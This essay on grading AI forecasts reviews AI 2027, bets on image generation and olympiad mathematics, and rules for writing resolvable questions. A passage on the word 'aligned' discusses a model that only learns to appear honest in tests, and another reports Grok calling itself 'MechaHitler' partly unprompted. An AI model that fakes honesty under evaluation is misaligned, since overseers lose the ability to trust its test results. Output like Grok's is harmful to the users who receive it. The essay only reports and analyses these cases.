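The evidence on uplift is also thin. A randomised trial by METR found that early-2025 AI tools slowed down experienced open-source programmers. Anthropic's technical staff, surveyed later, typically said that AI doubled their coding speed. The effect on research overall would be smaller, because experiments also have to wait for computing power. One reader of the assessment noted that individual estimates at Anthropic had ranged from 30 to 700 percent, and suspected that the assessment underestimated uplift. The assessors say they will watch for better studies.

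### A year's difference from the weights

The overall figure also depends on how the measures are combined. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and his co-authors averaged within categories first so that these seven wouldn't dominate, and got between 58 and 66 percent. Without that step, the mean of the 15 predictions is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent.

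The scenario's superintelligence would arrive in early 2030 at 58 percent and in the middle of 2028 at 84 percent. People who agree on all the facts can still reach dates a year and a half apart.

They used categories because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. That seems right, and it is hard to call the choice self-serving, since it made their scenario look less accurate. But no set of weights is neutral. Someone interested in AI's commercial importance would give more weight to revenue and less to uplift.

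In July 2026 they raised the overall figure towards 75 percent. At exactly 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the period it places in 2027 would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

These dates all assume a constant pace, but the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Adjusting the 65 percent estimate for this slowdown moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

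### "Aligned" and other words nobody can measure

Lifland and his co-authors judged the rest of the scenario sentence by sentence and found most of it on schedule. Some passages are easy to check. The scenario describes advertisements for AI assistants that can order a burrito, and OpenAI launched an agent with an animation of it booking a trip. The scenario also puts the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors concede the real lead was between zero and two months.

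Other passages depend on undefined words. AI 2027 says that companies "frequently" update their models instead of finishing them, and its authors counted this as correct. A reader who had imagined daily or weekly updates gave the prediction a B or B minus. AI 2027 also says that 2025 will have no more incidents as extreme as a chatbot telling a user to die, unless users provoke them. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts and partly on its own. The authors call this a potential counterexample and leave the question undecided.

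The hardest word to grade is "aligned". In the scenario, the company assures the government that its new model has been "aligned" and will refuse malicious requests. Lifland and his co-authors discuss hacking and biological weapons in their assessment of that passage, but don't say whether real models were aligned.

A grader could check whether a company had given such an assurance, or how often a model refused a fixed list of dangerous requests. Neither check would show whether the model was reliably honest or had only learned to appear so in tests. The researchers in the scenario can't tell either, because they can't read the model's goals from its internal workings. A serious failure could show that a model was misaligned, but a model could also be misaligned without having had one.

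AI 2027's authors acknowledge that its long passage about how companies train models was already true at publication, so it was an easy prediction. Counting those sentences as successes would overstate the scenario's accuracy, just as counting safe statements did for Heinlein.

### Should anyone grade a scenario?

People who write scenarios often say they are describing a plausible future, not the most probable one. A detailed story is almost bound to be wrong somewhere. If it contains 15 independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 15 are right is under 4 percent. It would be unreasonable to call *AI 2027* a failure because one detail was wrong.

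By early 2026, Lifland's own median date for the full automation of coding was in the early 2030s, and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2029. Both therefore thought it would probably happen later than in *AI 2027*. Suppose Kokotajlo gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, his forecast gets a Brier score of 0.06. A reader who took the title as a firm prediction would give him a score of 1.

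Calling a scenario "plausible" shouldn't exempt it from all grading, though, because no outcome could count against a story that only had to be possible. Lifland and his co-authors don't use the word that way, and they say they put a lot of effort into filling the scenario with falsifiable predictions. They describe one path in detail, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then move their forecasts earlier or later according to the pace. They could not have estimated a pace if events had gone in a completely different direction.

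Comparing events with a scenario is sensible, but it requires a fixed path, and AI 2027 now has more than one. For the end of 2026, a central path from the original model has AI completing coding tasks of about three work weeks with 80 percent success. A path from the newer model, adjusted by hand to match the scenario's speed, has it completing tasks of about a year. An AI system that could complete three-month tasks at the same success rate would be well ahead of the first path and well behind the second.

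## Bets on image generation and olympiad mathematics

Kurzweil worded his 1999 predictions himself, and ten and twenty years later volunteers had to work out what he meant. Two people who bet on a prediction have to agree on its wording before either knows who will win, and each has a reason to object to terms that favour the other. They can also name a judge to decide anything the terms don't cover.

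### Five prompts and a judge

In June 2022, OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, matched the general feel of a complicated request but often put the parts together wrongly. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected a few months of research to solve most such problems. A reader called Vitor disagreed and offered to bet. He argued that a model would need an internal picture of the world to get these scenes right, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

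Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms of the bet. On June 1, 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model available, and the two bettors would give it five prompts and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100, and the writer Gwern would judge if they disagreed. Because some models refused to draw people, a robot could stand in for a human.

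| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, a key in its mouth | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Digital art: a child rides through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
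| 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Who graded | Surge AI | Surge AI | Alexander | Alexander, then Gwern |

Alexander first claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, having judged that Google's Imagen got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Readers objected that he was judging his own bet too generously. Edwin Chen then had his team at Surge AI, his data-labeling company, grade the pictures, and they accepted only the cat. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait until 2025.

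Most of that dispute was about the phrase "correct in every particular". The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. The farmer raised a different problem, because Imagen had drawn a robot. The two men had agreed that a robot could replace a human but hadn't specified how closely it had to resemble a farmer, and Chen's team thought the robot didn't look much like a farmer.

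The clause about the date got less attention. The terms set the test for June 1, 2025, and did not provide for an early win. This probably did not affect who would win, since Alexander could still have chosen an older model on that date.

Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win that year "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The community forecast was 90 percent. In January 2024 Chen's team gave DALL-E 3 two passes out of five, which was not enough to win, so the forecast's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.81. Prediction market users had put the chance at 62 percent, and some reacted to the result with insults. They had been forecasting how strictly Chen would judge the images as well as how much image models would improve.

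Chen's team had to interpret the prompts too. *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* gives the cat prompt nine passes out of ten because the graders decided that the cat should be wearing the top hat, though grammatically it could have been the man.

By December 2024 the judges' strictness mattered less, because both of that month's scores were high enough to win the bet. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's newer model, Imagen 3, four out of five, and Alexander gave a set of its pictures three. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The colour of the basketball still needed a ruling, and Gwern was willing to count it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

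### What the image bet left unsettled

Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won on the bet's specific terms. But he objected to the suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts.

The pass mark gives him a good argument. If a model drew each picture correctly only 7 percent of the time, the chance of getting at least one of ten right would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent, so it would have a roughly even chance of passing at least three of the five prompts. A model that was right 20 percent of the time would almost always pass. Alexander himself thinks the earlier models got some scenes right by coincidence.

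ChatGPT 4o did much better than that, producing all five scenes on the first try. But it still made mistakes when Alexander asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. He attributes this to something like a limit on working memory, though he admits he can't prove it. Vitor had predicted that nobody would "truly" solve the problem without a much deeper advance, and five prompts could test only part of that claim. The bet settled who owed $100 and gave both sides a date by which image models had clearly improved.

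### Eight percent against sixteen

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI, staked their reputations instead of money. In November 2021 they discussed when an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would reach gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 percent, which made it possible to score.

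Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Under his rule, this was usually the sixth problem, with exceptions that depended on the subjects of the third and sixth. Readers pointed out that the rule might pick a problem that is hard for students but easy for a computer that can do long algebraic calculations.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had not quite agreed on a deadline. Yudkowsky had written about the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano meant a system that existed before the July contest. Christiano later said he would have given about a 10 percent chance to a version that allowed attempts at the 2025 problems until December. Traders on the prediction site Manifold argued over whether a new model's success on the 2024 problems would count, until the site's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* included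 a reply from Christiano that only the 2025 contest would count.

Before the contest, he also spelled out when he would concede, in a comment on Manifold:

- The AI could write its proofs in ordinary mathematical language or in a formal language that a computer can check.
- Only complete solutions would count, and the system had to finish each day's problems within four and a half hours.
- The developer could grade the answers itself, provided its conclusion looked defensible.
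- The developer had to choose the system in advance. It couldn't run a hundred and report the one that won.

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced on July 21, 2025 that a Google DeepMind model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The model scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier. The Manifold market resolved yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

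| Forecaster | Chance of gold | Brier score, given the gold | Brier score if there had been none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8 percent | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Yudkowsky | 16 percent | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| A commenter on Christiano's post | 30 percent | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Yudkowsky did better than Christiano, but both did much worse than a forecast of 50 percent, which would have scored 0.25. Christiano's other forecast, of 4 percent, was good. It scored 0.002 because neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under his rule.

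### The same July under other rules

Other questions about AI and the olympiad sounded alike but had different conditions.

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest reaches gold, and the developer may grade it | Yes |
| Olympiad officials grade the answers | Yes for Google, no for OpenAI |
| The proofs are in a formal language | The AI company Harmonic solved the same five problems this way |
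| People outside the developer could already use the model | Manifold resolved a question on this "no" |
| An open-model challenge or prize recognises the win | Traders' last prices implied "no" |

The olympiad's officials confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but did not check the model or how Google had run it. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers and had to agree on each mark. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warned against simple comparisons when companies don't disclose their methods in advance. He said that a team of students who could work together, receive hints and submit only their best answers might win gold even if none of them could earn a bronze alone. Google had given its model general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems. Christiano's rules didn't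 forbid this, but a stricter bet might have.

Researchers reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, solved five problems with the right prompting. In Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), the question's creator rejected this result because the prompts included hints and, by then, anyone could look up the solutions. He promised to pay the losing side double their potential winnings if the same prompts worked about as well on the 2026 problems. His objection was fair, although the original rules hadn't specified how much help a prompt could give.

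The strangest result came from the betting site Polymarket. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* reproduces its question, which opens with whether "any AI gets a gold medal". But the rules relied on two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, to establish a win. Yudkowsky had complained in 2021 that the Grand Challenge required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest. The trading firm XTX Markets, which founded the AIMO Prize fund, says it is for a "publicly-shared" model. Google and OpenAI had used unreleased experimental models. In the last trades listed, a share that would pay a dollar if the answer was yes cost a tenth of a cent. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also named the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets as its sources, so people who read only the title could easily have misjudged it in the same way.

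### One bit of evidence

Christiano had worked out in advance how much credit each forecaster should get for the result. Yudkowsky earned one bit because he had given the gold twice the probability that Christiano had. If there had been no gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent.

An observer who initially trusted both men equally and took their numbers at face value would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano first recommended this adjustment, then moved the recommendation to a footnote after a reader called it far too large. He acknowledged that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, and a small change in either number would have changed how much credit Yudkowsky earned.

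The result also depended on which problems were set. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who gave the five problems the models solved ratings between 5 and 25, and the sixth a 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or below. In 2024, an AI had already solved a problem rated 40. If one of the easy problems had been replaced with a hard one, the same models might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have had the better score.

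The two men's larger disagreement was whether AI will transform the world abruptly or after years of visibly faster economic growth. They had looked for a question that would test this directly. Yudkowsky thought the world economy was more likely to double within four years before any catastrophe on Christiano's view than on his own, but a bet on that might not pay out until the catastrophe was close. Christiano thought a gold medal would be real evidence that powerful AI was nearer, and expected it to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. But he also described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. After the result, one reader of the post said they had lost track of which underlying views had produced the disagreement.

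### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a larger bet, which Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks.

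At those stakes, Brundage would break even with a 91 percent chance of winning. But each man has pledged to donate his own stake whatever happens, so the bet decides only who chooses the charity. The 91 percent is therefore only a rough guide to Brundage's confidence, and the two ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

| Task | What a judge can check | What needs an opinion |
|---|---|---|
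| Follow a new film | Facts about the plot, and spoilers in the summary | Whether it knows "when to laugh" |
| Understand a new novel | Facts about the characters | Meanings that would be clear to ordinary people |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Invented facts | Whether they match the *New York Times* in quality |
| Learn a new video game | Time taken | "Almost any" game, and mastery of "the basics" |
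| Write legal briefs | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument is persuasive |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Length and known faults | Whether undiscovered faults remain |
| Write books | How much people helped | "Pulitzer-caliber" |
| Write screenplays | How much people helped | "Oscar-caliber" |
| Make scientific discoveries | How much people helped | "Nobel-caliber" |
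| Turn written proofs into a form that software can verify | Success on 20 papers out of 20 | Whether the formal version states the same theorem |

The proof task is the most clearly worded because it was amended after a mathematician objected. The amendment still does not specify how many pages of background a proof may require. The legal task is partly clear, since anyone can look up a citation.

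The three prize-level tasks are the vaguest and will probably decide the bet. Brundage wins only if AI succeeds at eight of the ten tasks, so even if it succeeds at the other seven, it must also produce a book, screenplay or discovery of the required quality. One reader thought these three tasks went well beyond AGI, although the two men consider eight successes strong evidence of general intelligence.

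Marcus and Brundage left such questions to a panel of judges "determined by mutual agreement", with broad discretion and months to decide if necessary. Alexander and Vitor had named their judge at the start, but Marcus and Brundage's announcement names no judges, so they may have to agree on the panel when both can already guess how a particular judge would vote.

The judges will also have to consider systems that nobody has built. Under the terms, a task counts if it is technically feasible with around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This protects Brundage if no company chooses to automate a task such as writing obituaries, because the absence of a working system won't by itself prove Marcus right. The tasks can't require ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed.

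Early in 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning. Marcus then predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions* marked him correct and said AI could perhaps pass the reading task. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 strengthen the case that AI could pass the video game task, though those small puzzle games fall far short of "almost any" new game. The bet has more than a year left to run.

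## How to write a gradeable forecast about AI

Many disputes over AI bets and forecasts were about wording that could have been fixed at the start. People who write questions for forecasting sites keep seeing the same flaws, and most fit one of four types.

| Defect | Forecast | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A term has several meanings | "This company will have the best AI model on June 30" | Leaderboards rank the models differently that day | Name the leaderboard and the score that counts |
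| The criteria don't cover what happens | "A journal article will find that speech recognition makes fewer errors than human transcribers" | An article finds this for business meetings but not for phone calls | Specify the kinds of speech, or say that one is enough |
| An irrelevant event meets the criteria | "The US government will nationalise an AI laboratory" | It rescues a bankrupt carmaker that has a driverless-car laboratory | Require AI to be the organisation's main business |
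| The intended event doesn't meet the criteria | "Congress will pass this AI bill" | Congress puts the same text in a defence bill | Describe what the law must do, whatever its name |

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of an AI agent that bets on prediction markets, excluded a market on AI model rankings because respected leaderboards can disagree on any given day. The market operator's choice of leaderboard would in effect have decided the winner.

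More detail can fix the first two defects but can also cause the fourth. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on the site Kalshi about whether the US would forgive student debt. The rules carefully defined broad debt relief but also required an executive order or a law. The government announced the relief by another route, so traders who had correctly expected it lost money.

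A forecast can avoid all four defects and still be uninformative. The outcome of a forecast based on the Atari test for "weakly general AI" may depend mostly on whether anyone runs the test. A date for automating every job depends on the job that is hardest to automate, so a threshold of 95 percent of jobs could give a much earlier date. Nobody would survive to reward a forecaster who correctly predicted human extinction.

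Naming the source that will settle a forecast seems to reduce disputes. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) examined 529,408 markets and found disputes in 1,634 of them, or 0.31 percent. The rate was 0.15 percent for markets that relied on a sports official and 1.01 percent for those with no identifiable source. Some of that difference probably comes from the subject, since the result of a match is easy to check however the rules are worded.

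The same study found that the odds of a dispute rose by 23 percent with each extra school grade of reading difficulty in the rules. The researchers think writers add clauses about unusual cases when they expect trouble. Among those risky markets, the ones with more complete rules had fewer disputes, so the link between reading difficulty and disputes isn't a reason to delete clauses.

Even good wording won't prevent every argument. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that language models couldn't reliably tell from the rules alone which Polymarket questions would end in a dispute. Disputes tended to come from conflicting reports, changing evidence and late official confirmation, so the judge also needs a rule for unclear cases.

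### Literal wording or the writer's intent

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that OpenAI will release a model called GPT-7 by the end of 2027. In November 2027, OpenAI releases an obvious successor to GPT-6 under a completely different name. The forecast gets a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.64 if the judge follows the wording and marks it false, but 0.04 if the judge follows the forecaster's intent and marks it true.

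Metaculus favours following a question's wording and compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read a question carefully and still interpret it differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. Their forecasts will also be less informative because they are answering different questions. Giving the judge more freedom can make this worse. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that if a lot of money depended on a vague question about chemical weapons in Ukraine, investors would research the question writer's sympathies instead of the war.

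Resolving a forecast by its exact wording can produce answers that seem absurd to outsiders. When US special forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, Polymarket ruled that the operation was not an invasion. Quartz reports that the contract required an offensive intended to establish control over some part of the country. Someone who read only the word "invade" could easily have expected a different ruling.

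*Systematizing epistemics* argues for grading forecasts by the intent of the question. Forecasters usually want clear rules, but the people who use forecasts want to know about what the question was meant to measure. For example, forecasters asked how many people would catch COVID-19 in early 2020 could end up predicting how fast governments would deploy tests. The essay compares this with accounting, where American standards rely on detailed rules while international standards rely more on principles that accountants have to apply. Detailed rules are more predictable, but they need constant updates as people find loopholes.

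In the discussion below the essay, its author proposes following a question's wording unless it is ambiguous, and then following its intent. One commenter objected that people disagree about what is clear. The essay recommends switching to a better source if the named one stops updating its figures, even though the wording may clearly require the old source. Metaculus, which favours the wording, also switches sources unless the question forbids it, so it still makes some use of intent.

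Polymarket shows how hard it is to apply intent consistently. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, a market's clear intent prevails over a strictly literal reading. But the guide also says that similar rules have led to different results. Under their rules, markets on a car race in Detroit and on New York's Democratic mayoral primary could both be resolved from credible news reports. The people who vote on disputed outcomes rejected such reports for the race, while the primary market was resolved from news reports without a dispute.

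The best way to grade an AI forecast is probably to follow its wording wherever that gives an answer. The forecast should also include a sentence on what it is meant to find out, which a named judge can use to fill gaps. It is even better if the writer anticipates the gaps and covers them in the wording. For example, Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 13?* reproduces rules under which a model counted if OpenAI named it GPT-5 or if people recognised it as the successor to GPT-4.

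### When to annul a forecast

If neither the wording nor the intent gives a fair answer, the judge can annul the question. Metaculus reserves annulment for cases where the facts are clear but the question isn't. When the facts themselves are too uncertain, it labels the question "ambiguous" instead, and it doesn't score annulled or ambiguous questions.

*How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a post on Manifold, argues that annulling a market should be a last resort, even though nobody loses their bet, because it throws away people's work and discourages careful forecasting. It also makes cheating possible. Someone could create a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas, bet heavily on "yes" and, if none arrive, annul the market by claiming that "aliens" was too vague. This trick would work even better with a market on AGI.

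Annulment can distort forecasts even when everyone is honest. Suppose a question asks whether an AI agent will pass a public trial, and the judge will annul it if no trial takes place. A forecaster thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a good enough agent will exist. If it exists, there is a 90 percent chance that its developer will agree to a trial. If it doesn't, the chance of a trial is only 20 percent. The chance of a pass, given that the question gets a score, is then

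0.40 × 0.90 / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 75 percent

The forecaster puts the chance that a good enough agent will exist at 40 percent but should answer 75 percent, because the annulment rule removes most of the cases in which AI falls short. A reader could easily mistake the 75 percent for the chance that such an agent will exist. Annulment distorts a forecast less when it is about equally likely whichever way the event turns out.

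A judge can sometimes avoid annulling a question by ruling that the event partly happened. On Manifold, for example, question writers can settle a market at 75 percent. Gil describes another safeguard, used by the prediction market Augur, which lets traders bet that a question will prove invalid. A high price for that bet is a sign to others that the wording is risky.

### A system that writes and resolves its own questions

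Clear questions take a long time to write, and a careful person needs about 13 minutes to resolve one, even with an AI's help. The automated system that Bosse and colleagues described in January 2026 does both jobs. It writes questions in five steps:

1. It starts from 2,500 "seeds", short texts that suggest a subject. In the test, 2,000 were news articles and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies.
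2. An AI agent with access to the web reads each seed, does some research and drafts up to seven rough questions.
3. Another agent adds the criteria. It defines the terms, sets a start and an end date, and identifies a source.
4. Separate agents check whether the question is worth forecasting, whether it is ambiguous, and whether an AI agent could resolve it. A question must get the top mark on all three.
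5. Software groups similar questions, and a language model removes duplicates.

The system refined 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, about 11 percent. The instructions for the third step contain good advice for human writers too. One is to avoid asking whether AI investment will pass $150 billion "according to a report" by a firm such as Gartner or McKinsey, because the firm may not publish such a report in time. Another is to replace a broad event with a specific sign of it. For instance, a writer could replace "war" between China and Taiwan with more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours.

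Three AI agents then resolved each question, and a fourth, based on a different model, helped resolve the 131 on which the first three disagreed. A human forecaster checked 100 of the results and found four errors. The agents had given the wrong answer to two questions and had answered two others that they should have annulled.

| What the check measured | Errors found in 100 | Estimated rate | 95 percent interval |
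|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need annulment | 3 | 3.9 percent | 1.1 to 8.4 percent |
| Wrong resolutions | 4 | 4.9 percent | 1.6 to 9.8 percent |

The estimates are slightly higher than the raw counts because the calculation starts by treating every error rate as equally likely. Bosse and his co-authors say that their questions need annulling less often than Metaculus questions, for which the rate is roughly 8 percent. But their sample of 100 is too small to establish this, since 8 percent falls within their interval. The comparison also favours the automated questions, which all ended within three months. Some Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves much more time for a source to disappear.

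Outside experts rated 149 of the generated questions. They accepted 75 percent and considered 17 percent trivial or uninteresting and 8 percent ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The system's agents often can't fill in a web form, search an interactive database or find a figure in a long document. They also struggle to confirm that something obscure did not happen, since a lack of search results proves little. The researchers sorted the questions into 12 subjects, none of which was AI, so the error rates may not apply to forecasts about AI labs and benchmarks.

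Writing questions from news articles can also produce too many questions whose answer is "yes". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that this happens when the articles describe events that have already occurred. A forecaster can then guess the answer to an oddly specific question, because nobody would have thought to ask it unless the event had happened. Bosse and his co-authors mostly avoided this by asking about events that were still in the future, and only 29 percent of their questions resolved "yes".

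Using such a system to test a public figure's prediction is risky, because its instructions prioritize a good question over one that is faithful to the original, and tell the agent to adjust thresholds until the outcome is uncertain. That makes sense for comparing forecasters. But if a chief executive says AI will do nearly all of a job and the system changes this to half, the question no longer tests what the executive said.

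### Grading long free text

Far less is known about how to grade a long forecast written in ordinary prose. The people who graded Kurzweil's book and *AI 2027* devised their own methods, and there is still no agreed way to divide an essay into claims, weight them and score the whole.

Some research covers parts of the problem. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, in *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, propose inferring a probability from the wording when the writer hasn't given one. The forecast can then be scored, but someone still has to decide what the event was. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generates questions that take a short written answer instead of a yes or no, but each comes with a source, a date and a required format, all of which an essay lacks.

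Language models may be able to help judge forecasts. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* found that advanced models mostly agreed with the final rulings in Polymarket disputes, but each of those disputes had a written rule and a limited set of answers. For now, someone writing a long forecast can help future graders most by attaching a list of the claims that should count, with dates and probabilities.

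### Rewriting "AI agents will soon replace customer-service staff"

This sentence has no date, place or probability, and "replace" could mean that AI can do the work, that a product that does it is on sale, that people have adopted it, or that employment has fallen. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend writing a series of specific questions for claims this broad.

The rewriting below uses one forecast for each meaning. All the thresholds and probabilities are invented, as are the trial and the company survey.

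| | Feasibility | Product on sale | Adoption | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000 recent phone and written requests to a US bank, a retailer and an airline | Products open to any US business | US companies with at least 500 employees | Everyone employed in the US |
| Measure | One AI agent settles at least 80 percent without human help | A seller publishes a price and guarantees that its agent will settle at least 80 percent of requests without human help | At least 30 percent say AI agents settle most customer requests without human help | Customer service representatives' share of employment is at least 25 percent lower than in 2026 |
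| Source | A university trial, paid for in advance | The seller's website | A yearly survey of companies | US Bureau of Labor Statistics, yearly averages by occupation |
| Date | By December 31, 2027 | By December 31, 2028 | Survey for late 2029 | Average for 2030 |
| Probability | 85 percent | 70 percent | 40 percent | 35 percent |
| If the source disappears | Three judges, named now, decide from published evidence | Use an archived copy of the page | Use another survey that asked at least 300 such companies the same question that year, or annul | Use the closest category that the bureau publishes for both years, or annul |

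The table still needs a few definitions. In the trial, an agent "settles" a request if an independent reviewer judges from the record that the customer got a correct and complete answer. It would be easier to count customers who don't call back, but an agent could then succeed by making people give up. The trial covers only existing agents, which makes the forecast easier to grade than one that uses the AI Impacts definition of "feasible".

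For the product forecast, a private test with selected customers doesn't count, but open sign-up does. The GPT-5 release rules made the same distinction. The employment forecast uses a share of all jobs, so a recession that affected every occupation equally wouldn't make it come true. The share could still fall without AI if companies moved the work abroad.

A forecast also has to set separate deadlines for the event and for the data that will confirm it. Under Polymarket's practice for executive orders, a market resolves "no" if the order isn't in the official register by noon the next day, even if the president signed it in time. Here, the bureau won't publish its average for 2030 until 2031, so the forecast should allow until June 30, 2031 for the figure. The other forecasts can also allow six months for their data.

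Fallback sources need to be specific, because a vague one could restart the argument that naming a leaderboard was meant to prevent. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the second best AI model on September 30?* reproduces a rule that keeps the market open while a leaderboard is temporarily offline. If the leaderboard disappears permanently, the rule allows "another resolution source" but doesn't name one.

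Linking the forecasts makes the reasoning visible. Suppose the forecaster thinks employment has a 50 percent chance of falling that far if the adoption forecast comes true, and a 25 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is

0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 35 percent

A reader who agrees about adoption but expects companies to keep their staff can say which number to change. Splitting a question may also improve the forecast. When Bosse and his co-authors had an AI system research three to five smaller questions before answering the main one, its average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

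The set also needs a heading that matches its contents, so "AI will replace customer-service staff" won't do. "When will AI agents handle customer service, and what will happen to the jobs?" is better. Below it should come a plain statement for readers who won't study the table:

> These forecasts do not imply that most customer-service workers will lose their jobs by 2030, and a fall in the number of these workers would not by itself show that AI caused it.

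### Scoring the set

Suppose an agent settles 84 percent of the requests in the trial, and a company starts selling an agent with the required guarantee in May 2028. The organisation behind the yearly survey closes in 2029. Another survey of 420 large companies that year included the same question, so the judge uses its result, 22 percent. By 2030, customer service representatives' share of employment has fallen by 11 percent.

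| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score | Score for 85 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 85 percent | Happened | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Product on sale | 70 percent | Happened | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Adoption | 40 percent | Did not happen | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Employment | 35 percent | Did not happen | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Average | – | – | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The last column is for someone who was 85 percent sure that AI agents would replace customer-service staff and didn't distinguish between the four meanings. That person does slightly better than the forecaster on the product and much worse on adoption and employment. If the two had argued only about the original sentence, a software seller could have called the 85 percent forecast right in 2028, and a trade union could have called it wrong in 2030.

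Because the adoption forecast didn't come true, the judge annuls the linked employment forecast that assumed it would and scores the other employment forecast, which gave 25 percent, at 0.06. Metaculus handles its conditional questions this way. The writer expected this annulment from the start, so nobody can use it to escape a bad score.

### Marking up a speech or essay

Most predictions about AI will never be written in a gradeable form, but a reader can still mark up a text and keep the marked-up copy for later. Metaculus defines a prediction as a statement of what someone thinks will happen, where the outcome is somewhat uncertain. On its pages for public figures, it counts only predictions the figures made themselves, not those of their spokespeople.

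Here is an invented speech that the head of a software company gives on March 1, 2027.

| Sentence | Mark | Reason or reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI already handles half of our calls." | Not a forecast | It is a claim about the present, which a journalist could check today |
| "By the end of 2028, we will open an office in Tokyo." | Gradeable | The event, place and date are clear enough |
| "Within five years, most call centres will run on AI." | Gradeable once the reader states a reading | "Run on AI" may mean using some AI or settling most calls without a person, and the speaker doesn't name a country |
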